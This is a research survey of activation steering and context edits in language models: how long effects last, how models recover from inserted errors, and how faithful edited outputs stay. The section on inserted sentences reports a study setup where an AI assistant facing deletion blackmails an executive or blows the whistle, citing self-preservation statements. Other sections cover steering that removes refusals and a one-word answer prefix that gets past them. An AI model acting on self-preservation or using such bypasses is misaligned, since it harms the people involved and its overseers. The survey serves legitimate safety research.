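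The conversations lasted five turns for honesty (20 scenarios) and ten for compassion (40 conversations), with a second copy of the model playing the user. All three methods maintained the intended behaviour to the end, but they differed in repetition, as in the 20-turn test. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed vector but stayed stable under the mirror method. Coherence also declined over the ten turns under the fixed vector but not under either selective method. The intended behaviour was similarly stable in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

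These edits did more than steer each new reply. They also changed the activations at the tokens of the malicious prompt, so the cache held an altered version of the instruction they were opposing. Single-reply tests on Llama show how much this mattered. A judge scored the intended trait from 0 to 100:

| Method | Honesty, reply tokens only | Honesty, all tokens | Compassion, reply tokens only | Compassion, all tokens |
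|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 38 | 75 | 62 | 78 |
| Target | 42 | 77 | 62 | 75 |
| Mirror | 42 | 62 | 62 | 71 |

Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the malicious prompts, compared with 93 and 81 under well-meaning ones. Steering only the reply recovered about a fifth to a quarter of the lost honesty. With the fixed vector, steering the prompt's tokens as well raised that to about three quarters. An unaltered instruction in the history can therefore keep most of its effect even when every generated token is steered.

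The multi-turn runs all steered both the prompt and the replies, so they don't show how long the effect of steering only the replies would last. Herbster and colleagues also chose the layers and strengths from single-reply results and relied on an automated judge. Their well-meaning baseline replaced the malicious prompt. A closer comparison would keep that prompt and add an instruction to be honest after it, once in some conversations and at every turn in others, and compare both with the steered runs.

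## Do language models undo edits to their activations or their text?

Language models sometimes undo edits to both their activations and their text in the middle of an answer. They rarely did so under continuous steering. In a test of five models, one openly corrected itself in 3.8% of answers and the other four in less than 1%. Models that reason in writing before they answer recover much more often from a single mistake inserted into their reasoning. But when a model answers directly, a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

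### Restarting an answer under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. For each answer, they added the direction of one unrelated feature to the residual stream at every generated token, so a model could recover only by counteracting the steering while it continued.

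Because weak steering changes little and strong steering produces gibberish, McKenzie and colleagues set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for a first attempt that scored 30 out of 100 on average. A second model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored them. It began a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

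Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. About half of those restarts raised the score, hence the 3.8% recovery rate (roughly 185 answers). The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model, but McKenzie and colleagues tested only five models from two families, so they can't tell whether size, architecture or training made the difference.

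A recovery could also be incomplete. In one answer about probability, steering towards body positions made the model write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which is from optics.

The 3.8% excludes answers that drifted back to the question without any explicit mention of the change. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but dropped it because it was too generous. Answers it rated at least 8 out of 10 averaged 3.3 when a human rated them. Silent recovery may therefore be more common than open recovery, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. Steering vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of open recovery, 3.6% of 278 answers, so open recovery does not depend on autoencoder features.

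### What sets off a restart

A restart could begin with the altered activations or with the off-topic text they produce. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into new answers and let the model continue without steering. This turned the activation edit into a history edit:

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
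|---|---|---|
| Steering throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Off-topic text inserted, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |

Off-topic text alone could make the model restart, and the model corrected it more often and more successfully than it corrected ongoing steering. Multiplying the columns gives recovery in about 7% to 13% of answers for the history edit and 1% to 1.5% for the activation edit. The steered rate is below the earlier 7.4% because this comparison used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers. Even without steering, the model openly restarted in fewer than 14% of answers.

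The steering continues after a restart, so the corrected answer has to stay on topic despite it. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared the text after the correction with new steered continuations. The original text after the correction scored 54.5, while the new continuations scored 8.7 when they started from nothing and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage as long as the correction. On-topic text in the history explains about half of the improvement, and McKenzie and colleagues treat the rest as possible resistance to the steering itself. Some of that remainder may come from selection, because they chose the 447 answers for having improved, while the new continuations could turn out well or badly.

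They also looked for features linked to self-correction by comparing the model's activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to something else. They found 26 features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity left recovery at 4.2%, so the drop was specific to the chosen set. But most recoveries still happened with the 26 features zeroed, and about half of the features were at least as active on on-topic text as on off-topic text, so the set isn't a simple detector of distraction. On 20 new questions, recovery fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three answers with about 240 in each condition.

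A written instruction changed the rate far more. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning was less useful, because training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

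### One wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine such models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved. They cut the reasoning off at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and in most conditions changed only the last step before the cut. Some edits added a wrong calculation or an invented mathematical fact. Others inserted a Wikipedia paragraph, random characters, the opening of reasoning about another subject, or a correct step by a different model. The original model then continued from each edited version eight times.

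In most cases the models still reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Even when von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with room for reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%. Recovery depended more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had started it. At the 30% point, QwQ-32B recovered in at least 97% of cases whichever of three models had started, while the smallest model never recovered in more than 68%.

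Recovery often began with a sentence of doubt, such as one starting with "Wait". About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. The share jumped right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and recovering from a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by more than 50% in all nine.

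Paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrase cut expressions of doubt to about 7% of sentences, and the models expressed doubt at nearly the same low rate when they continued. Unlike the other edits, it rewrote the whole chain up to that point, so none of the earlier reasoning remained in its original style. In most models, the reasoning also became much shorter.

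These problems made factual errors easier to recover from. The question stayed in the prompt and the model was known to be able to solve it, so a wrong step conflicted with evidence the model could still use.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

An inserted sentence has more chance to change the outcome when a decision has no single correct answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a fictional office where an AI assistant reads that the company is about to wipe it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some runs, the assistant blackmails him. A second scenario involves whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage such actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning.

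Some of the sentences used in the edits were written by hand, some came from a different model, and some came from the same model in another run. For a fourth group, the model wrote many possible next sentences at the point of the edit, and only those with the intended meaning were kept. The model could plausibly have written these resampled sentences there.

The first three kinds had little effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing altogether. The immediate effects were much closer together. A judge compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it:

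| Inserted sentence | Plan changed, blackmail | No effect, blackmail | Plan changed, whistleblowing | No effect, whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 14.0% |
| From another model | 64.2% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 25.7% |
| Same model, another run | 62.0% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 7.1% |

Handwritten sentences changed the blackmail plan almost as often as resampled ones, but the change rarely lasted until the decision. Macar and colleagues say that sentences from outside the context often read as out of place, and that models ignore or quickly overwrite them. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, since the comparison matched the two kinds only by broad meaning.

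A longer insertion of the model's own text had a more lasting effect. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 chains of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that had no hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence accounted for most of the bias. The reasoning was slightly slanted throughout, and the model continued it without immediately backtracking.

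### Removed steps that come back

Deleting a step may achieve little if the model writes the same idea again. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the match is close enough, they repeat the process from that sentence. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

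Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other category. Planning statements were harder to remove. To find out how much a sentence matters once its content is truly gone, Macar and colleagues kept only the continuations in which nothing similar reappeared. They then compared the model's decisions with and without the content:

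importance = sum over decisions a of p_absent(a) × log [p_absent(a) / p_present(a)]

If the model had only two possible decisions, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 40% would give an importance score of 0.081, and a fall from 60% to 57% would give about 0.002. Self-preservation statements scored between 0.001 and 0.003, so removing them hardly changed the outcome. Planning statements scored higher. When statements were deleted only once, without checking whether their content returned, all the categories looked about equally important. Deleting a step only once can therefore underestimate how much the model depends on it.

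### Continuing from errors already in the context

Models that answer without written reasoning often follow an error with more errors instead of correcting it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

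Sinha and colleagues scored only the latest addition, so 52 counted as correct if the history gave a wrong total of 40 and the next number was 12. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. It dropped somewhat even with an error-free history, so context length caused part of the decline, but the errors made it worse. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that training a model to predict the likeliest continuation leads it to continue an error-filled history with more errors, much as the Bayesian account of consistency would predict.

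Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes. That fits the recovery von Recum and colleagues found in models that had room to reconsider and usually faced only one inserted mistake. In the running-total test, the models had to answer immediately after up to 99 turns of history that could contain many errors.

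The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model wrote down and read back at each step remained reliable where the running total failed. The counter only had to increase by 1, whereas the running total required a lookup and an addition of up to two digits.

### Deleting a history of repeated drafts

If earlier outputs keep a model on the wrong course, deleting them might help. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a particular word in a particular position. After every draft, a program listed all the remaining faults, and the model could revise up to eight times. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one.

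Jiang and colleagues took 868 of these repeated drafts from three models and continued each in two ways. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and its list of faults. They then measured how often the next draft escaped the repetition and how often the model finally met every requirement. The figures below are the changes after deleting the earlier dialogue, in percentage points:

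| Model | Requirement | States | Change in escape | Change in final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Word position | 180 | +17.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Last word of sentence | 59 | −18.6 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence length | 45 | +33.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Word position | 179 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Last word of sentence | 32 | −25.0 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Sentence length | 180 | −31.7 | +0.6 |
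| Falcon-H1 7B | Word position | 111 | +36.0 | +0.9 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Last word of sentence | 71 | −60.6 | −1.4 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Sentence length | 11 | +18.2 | +27.3 |

The deletion sometimes changed the next draft a lot, in either direction, but final success changed by at most 6.2 points in eight of the nine rows. The ninth row has only 11 states, too few to support a conclusion.

The way the states were chosen explains some of the negative figures. In some states, the model's first revision was identical to its draft. Deleting the earlier dialogue then leaves the same task, draft and list of faults that produced the repetition, so a model that always picks the most likely token will repeat the draft. When Jiang and colleagues excluded these states, some of the effects reversed, including Qwen's fall of 31.7 points.

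A separate test on texts of an exact length used repeated drafts from the third revision onward. Deleting the history raised the rate of escape from repetition by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, so most runs still failed. A smaller test varied how much of the dialogue GLM kept. The escape rate was 10.0% with the full history, 25.0% with the last two exchanges, 51.7% with the last one and 66.7% with none, while success never exceeded 5.0%. Earlier drafts clearly influenced whether GLM repeated itself, but removing them did little to help it meet the requirements.

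### Inserted text that disagrees with earlier activations

Text that an editor inserts also differs from text the model wrote in that the activations before it may have pointed to different words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether this matters. He asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" into their answers. When he asked on the next turn whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident.

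Lindsey then repeated the test after adding a vector for the inserted word to the activations at positions before the answer. The text was identical, but the models accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes made up a reason for it. Vectors for unrelated words did not have the same effect. The models' answers about the word therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the text, as the choice between zones did in Berg and Kaiser's test.

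The experiment measured what a model reported about one word when asked, not whether inserted text influences later outputs for longer when the earlier activations agree with it. Such agreement might help explain why resampled sentences changed decisions more than handwritten ones, since the model gave the resampled sentences a reasonable probability at the point of the edit. Neither study tested that explanation.

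## How much of the original output does each kind of edit preserve?

Activation edits have usually damaged more of the output than prompts, though recent steering methods match or beat prompting on several tests of single answers. History edits can also do damage. An instruction can lower the quality of a whole answer, and badly drawn frames in a rewritten history give the model wrong information about things the edit wasn't meant to change. The measured damage also depends on what the edited output is compared with.

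### Preservation, accuracy and fluency

Researchers use "fidelity" to mean at least three things. Preservation is how closely the edited output matches the original outside the intended change. Accuracy is how closely the edited output matches the correct result of the edit. Fluency is whether the text still reads as normal prose.

Preservation and accuracy can conflict. If an edit in Rayworld moves aside a near disc that was hiding a far one, the far disc should appear in the next frame. A model that keeps it hidden preserves more of the original frame but gets the edited world wrong. Similarly, if an edit makes the ball in a story move right, a later sentence about it hitting the left wall has to change. Fluency doesn't guarantee preservation or accuracy, since a story about a different ball could also be fluent.

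Accuracy is the most informative of the three, but it requires a known right answer. Brodjian and colleagues get one from the simulator, and their Edit Fidelity measures accuracy over the whole output. Free text rarely has a single correct edited version, so most language-model studies measure fluency instead. Some also test preservation by checking whether a steered model can still answer exam questions.

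### Keeping the random draws the same

Language models usually sample each token at random, so two runs can differ even without an edit. Suppose a model chooses the ball's colour with probabilities of 50% for red, 30% for blue and 20% for green, and an edit to the ball's direction leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the edited and unedited runs use separate random draws, they choose the same colour with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The edit would therefore seem to change the colour 62% of the time, even though it has no effect on the colour probabilities. Over five independent choices like this one, the two runs would agree on all five less than 1% of the time.

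Reusing the same random draws in both runs solves this problem. One way to do so is the Gumbel-max method. For each candidate token i, the program draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

and picks the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ. This picks each token with exactly its probability pᵢ. For the edited run, the program keeps every gᵢ and replaces pᵢ with the edited probability p′ᵢ. If the probabilities are the same, so is the token.

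The method also limits which changes can occur. Suppose the unedited run picks token i and the edited run picks token j. Then

log pᵢ + gᵢ > log pⱼ + gⱼ and log p′ⱼ + gⱼ > log p′ᵢ + gᵢ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ. The output can therefore switch from token i to token j only if the edit multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. For example, if an edit moves ten percentage points of probability from blue to green, the colour can switch from red to green but not from red to blue.

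The comparison becomes less exact after the first changed token, because the two runs then have different histories. If the edited text is one word longer, the stored draws also line up with different words. Some experiments avoid random draws by always taking the most likely token, as Mishra and colleagues do when they compare steered and unsteered answers. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can then switch which one is chosen and alter everything that follows.

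Brodjian and colleagues need neither method, because they score the predicted frame or the full set of move probabilities. Most of the language-model results below are averages over many separate answers, so they can show that steering lowers quality, but not which parts of a particular answer it changed.

### Damage in the disc and board models

An edited prediction can be inaccurate because the edit is incomplete or because it damages something else. Comparing the Edit Index with Edit Fidelity helps to separate the two. If a prediction were a mixture of only the correct edited frame, with weight w, and the unedited frame, with weight 1 − w, its Edit Index would be 2w − 1 and its Edit Fidelity would be w. An edit that damages nothing else should therefore have a fidelity of about (index + 1)/2, and a lower fidelity suggests additional errors. The comparison is rough because the published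 scores are averages and the model's ordinary predictions also contain small errors.

| Edit | Edit Index | Fidelity of a clean mixture | Measured Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayworld, linear probe, chosen for effect | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Rayworld, linear probe, chosen for fidelity | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Rayworld, inverse map, chosen for effect | +0.59 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Rayworld, inverse map, chosen for fidelity | +0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
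| Rayworld, last frame replaced | −0.09 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Rayworld, complete edited history | +0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Othello variant, reachable board | +0.88 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Othello variant, unreachable board | +0.65 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Brodjian and colleagues first chose each editor's settings for the largest effect, then repeated the comparison with the settings that gave the highest fidelity. For the linear probe, this tripled the fidelity to 0.13, but mostly by weakening the edit. The index fell to −0.45, so the prediction was closer to the unedited world than before. The non-linear probe changed in the same way, with fidelity rising from 0.04 to 0.11 and the index falling from −0.16 to −0.59. The inverse map's results barely changed, because it has no strength setting and the only choice is where to write. The same editors succeeded under both ways of choosing settings.

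Replacing the last frame had almost the same effect as the linear probe edit (−0.09 and −0.10), but its fidelity was 0.37, compared with 0.04 for the probe edit. The history edit left the disc's position uncertain, while the activation edit also introduced errors that an incomplete move would not explain. The history edit may have had higher fidelity because the replacement frame was a valid picture, which the model could process normally.

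The two Othello rows come from the variant with adjacent placement and no flipping. Brodjian and colleagues swapped the colours of one black piece and one white piece. This keeps the number of each colour the same, so a real game could produce some of the resulting boards. They tested 1,000 reachable boards and 1,000 unreachable ones. On the unreachable boards, the inverse map moved the intended squares most of the way to their correct values, but the error over the whole board was only 8% lower than with no edit. The rules still define the legal moves on an unreachable board, but training never required the model to find them.

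Unreachability doesn't always cause this damage. In standard Othello, the same two-piece edit had a fidelity of 0.71 on reachable boards and 0.69 on unreachable ones. Even in the variant, an inverse map fitted only to positions after 20 moves had a fidelity of 0.75 on unreachable boards with one recoloured piece. When Brodjian and colleagues applied that map one move earlier or later, the fidelity fell to about −4, an error roughly five times as large as with no edit. Judged only by its Edit Index of about −0.25, the edit would look weak rather than destructive.

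Writing to the activations can do damage even when the target is the state the model is already in. Brodjian and colleagues tested this in standard Othello by replacing the activations with those the inverse map produced for the unedited board. The error stayed low when they did this after the fourth or fifth block, but rose substantially everywhere else.

### Stronger steering and less coherent text

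When an edit damages a language model's output, the text usually becomes repetitive or stops making sense. Bhalla and colleagues measured this in 2024 by steering four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, towards ten topics such as coffee, chess and yoga. They used 210 open-ended prompts and generated 30 tokens for each. The editing methods included steering vectors, probes, sparse autoencoders and two "lens" methods, which translate a hidden vector into scores for words in the vocabulary. To make an edit, a lens method raises the chosen word's score and translates the result back into a hidden vector.

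The benchmark measures strength as the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. Success rose with strength and then levelled off, and at high strengths every method produced repetition. The useful range could be narrow. In one published example, a change of 0.6 produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, which scored 7 for coherence. With a different prompt, a change of 0.7 produced a song title that kept repeating "Yoga" and scored 3.

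The two lens methods offered the best balance among the activation edits. They produced the chosen topic in about 50% and 60% of answers while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited average. But in all three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any activation edit. Sparse autoencoders had the further disadvantage of changing the activations whenever they reconstruct them, even if the editor leaves every feature alone. The answers were short and the models are now old, so these results reflect steering in 2024 rather than what it can do now.

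*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) examines these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steered on seven behaviours relevant to alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, where answers break off. Collapse could be abrupt, and how easily it happened depended on the behaviour and on whether steering increased or reduced that behaviour. A steering strength that leaves the text intact for one behaviour may therefore ruin it for another. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the intended effect.

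### States that no prompt produces

Steering might cause this damage by putting the model into states that it never reaches when processing text. Mishra and colleagues treat the model as a function from prompts to activations and prove that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state. They therefore call steered activations non-surjective.

Take a steered prompt and any other prompt that might reproduce its state. Let r + v be the steered activation, where v is the steering vector, and let r′ be the other prompt's ordinary activation. With Θ standing for the model's weights, define

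g(Θ, v) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

The two states match only where g = 0. Under the paper's assumptions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights and a random vector have probability zero of landing in. When v = 0, g is the squared distance between two ordinary activations. An earlier proof shows that different prompts almost surely give different activations, so g isn't zero everywhere, and the probability that a given prompt matches is zero. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

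A real steering vector is a difference of means that depends on the model's weights, so it isn't random. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues construct, for each pair of prompts, one set of weights that makes g greater than zero, which is enough for the argument. They assume that the example texts used to compute the vector don't all have the same length or share a token at the same position.

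The theorem doesn't measure how unnatural a steered state is. The same argument would apply to a vector a billionth of the usual size, which would almost never change a word of the output. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so exact matches may be possible in practice.

Mishra and colleagues then searched for matching prompts in three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used ten harmful requests, steered so that the model would stop refusing, and ten ordinary questions, steered towards an "evil" persona. They first used SIPIT, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the required activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. SIPIT recovered every original prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token, in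 any model or prompt. The nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt.

A token's activation depends only on that token and those before it. Within the search's numerical tolerance, the failure at the first position therefore rules out every prompt that would have to match the steered text from its first token. A longer prompt could still match it from a later position. The second test checked this possibility by placing 1 to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the new one. Llama-3.2-1B began to comply at 32 to 64 examples, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

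The second test covers very few of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. A long prefix also changes much more than the model's tendency to refuse, so the total distance could grow even if the part that controls refusal moved closer to the steered state. The searches make it unlikely that a match is easy to find, but only the theorem rules out an exact match.

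Different internal states can produce much the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a one-word history edit, which made the model begin its answer with "Here". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase was 39.7% without any edit, 98.1% with "Here" and 100% with steering. The two edits had very different effects in a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its activations, where the share was 0% with "Here" and 91% with steering.

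### Steering that copies a prompt

Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a steered state can come to a prompted one. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this for a prompt that made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic. They took the difference between the prompt's and the steering's effects on the activations, and divided its size by the size of the prompt's effect. A score of 0 means the steering reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, and 1 means the steered model is no closer to the prompted one than an unsteered model is. Steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 further on, so the later layers made its effect more like the prompt's. From layer 10 onward, their own method, which steers at every layer, matched the prompt's effect more closely than other prompts with an equivalent instruction did.

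Their method learns how strongly to edit each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. The learned values w and b determine how much of the vector, if any, each token receives. In the main version, training adjusts z, w and b, but not α, so that the steered activations resemble those a steering prompt produces. When a prompt sometimes fails, Heyman and Vandeputte train mostly on its successful, coherent answers, so the trained steering could work better than the prompt.

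They tested three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and adjusted each method's strength until its coherence matched that of prompting. The scores show how strongly the answers expressed the trait, out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned strengths, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
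| Constant strength trained to copy the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned strengths, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer method with learned strengths beat prompting in all three models, though only by about a point in the two Llama models. A constant strength did almost as well when applied at all layers, so most of the gain seems to come from editing every layer and training the edit to copy a prompt. Comparing methods at equal coherence also matters, because letting coherence fall to 80 out of 100 would raise the difference-of-means score for Qwen from 34.8 to 74.8 and make a weak method look much better.

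Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AxBench, which is scored out of 2, the all-layer method beat prompting by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and by 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, and relevance dropped noticeably on Gemma-2-2B.

The best version of steering with learned strengths at all layers beat prompting on answer-format instructions in one of four models, by 1.9 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, it trailed prompting by 13.8 points. Some format instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single steering direction can't express. Adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised accuracy in all four models. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, while coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

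### Stopping the edit early

An editor can also limit the damage by steering fewer tokens. Zhu and Zhu call their edits of one or five tokens prefix steering. They took the idea from their result on matching a prompt's effect on an attention head, and they use ordinary difference-of-means directions for the edits.

Damage here means the drop in how many exam questions the model answers correctly after steering. For each length of edit on OLMo 3 7B, the strength was chosen to give the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited exam score. An edit allowed by this rule could still lower the model's score by a fifth. A short edit kept most of the safety effect of steering every token. Longer edits added a little control but reduced accuracy more. When every token was steered, increasing the strength improved safety slightly but lowered the exam score substantially.

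Zhu and Zhu then compared prefix steering with prompting in four models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final mathematics answer in a box. Steering gave more control over safety and over writing the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that boxing is easier to prompt for than plain text because models already tend to box such answers.

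Steering that weakened gradually or adapted its strength to the text sometimes gave more control than a short edit, but no such schedule consistently improved both control and exam accuracy. Short edits therefore seem useful when preserving the model's other abilities matters more than getting the strongest effect.

### What history edits cost

Changing the history can alter the probability of every later token, including tokens unrelated to the intended change. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting test, adding the instruction to the prompt lowered coherence in all four models, by 1.8 to 9.0 points out of 100. Part of the drop may come from the formats themselves, since an answer in an unusual format may look less coherent to a judge. Even rewording a history can matter, as accuracy fell when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning without changing its meaning.

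Deleting or replacing part of the history can also remove information the model needs. If the sentence about the ball's direction also gave its colour, a replacement for the whole sentence would have to include the colour too. An activation edit leaves the original sentence in the input but may still disturb how the model uses it.

In Rayworld, the cost of a history edit depended on how well the new frames were drawn. Brodjian and colleagues replaced frames with exact renders and with drawings from a small network:

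| Frames replaced | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact | +0.36 | 0.55 |
| Three exact | +0.63 | 0.68 |
| Two drawn | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| Three drawn | +0.09 | 0.41 |
| Ten drawn | +0.46 | 0.46 |

Ten drawn frames moved the disc further towards its new position than two exact frames did, but gave a less accurate picture overall. The rewritten history that made an edit last 15 steps also contained drawing errors, but Brodjian and colleagues did not score its fidelity.

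### Measuring fidelity and persistence together

No published study appears to measure how accurate both kinds of edit remain over several steps. Xenos and colleagues come closest for language models. They tracked both the concept and fluency over 20-turn conversations, under a prompt and under steering, but did not measure how much of the original output either method preserved. Yao and colleagues followed a world model's accuracy for eight steps after an activation edit, but made no history edit for comparison.

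The missing test could be run in Rayworld, since its simulator can render the correct frame at every step. Starting from the same teleport, an experimenter could compare a one-shot activation edit, an activation edit repeated at every step, and a history of exact frames. Scoring all three with the Edit Index and Edit Fidelity at each of the 15 steps would show whether an edit that lasts also stays accurate. Brodjian and colleagues describe extending their measures to rollouts as the natural next step.
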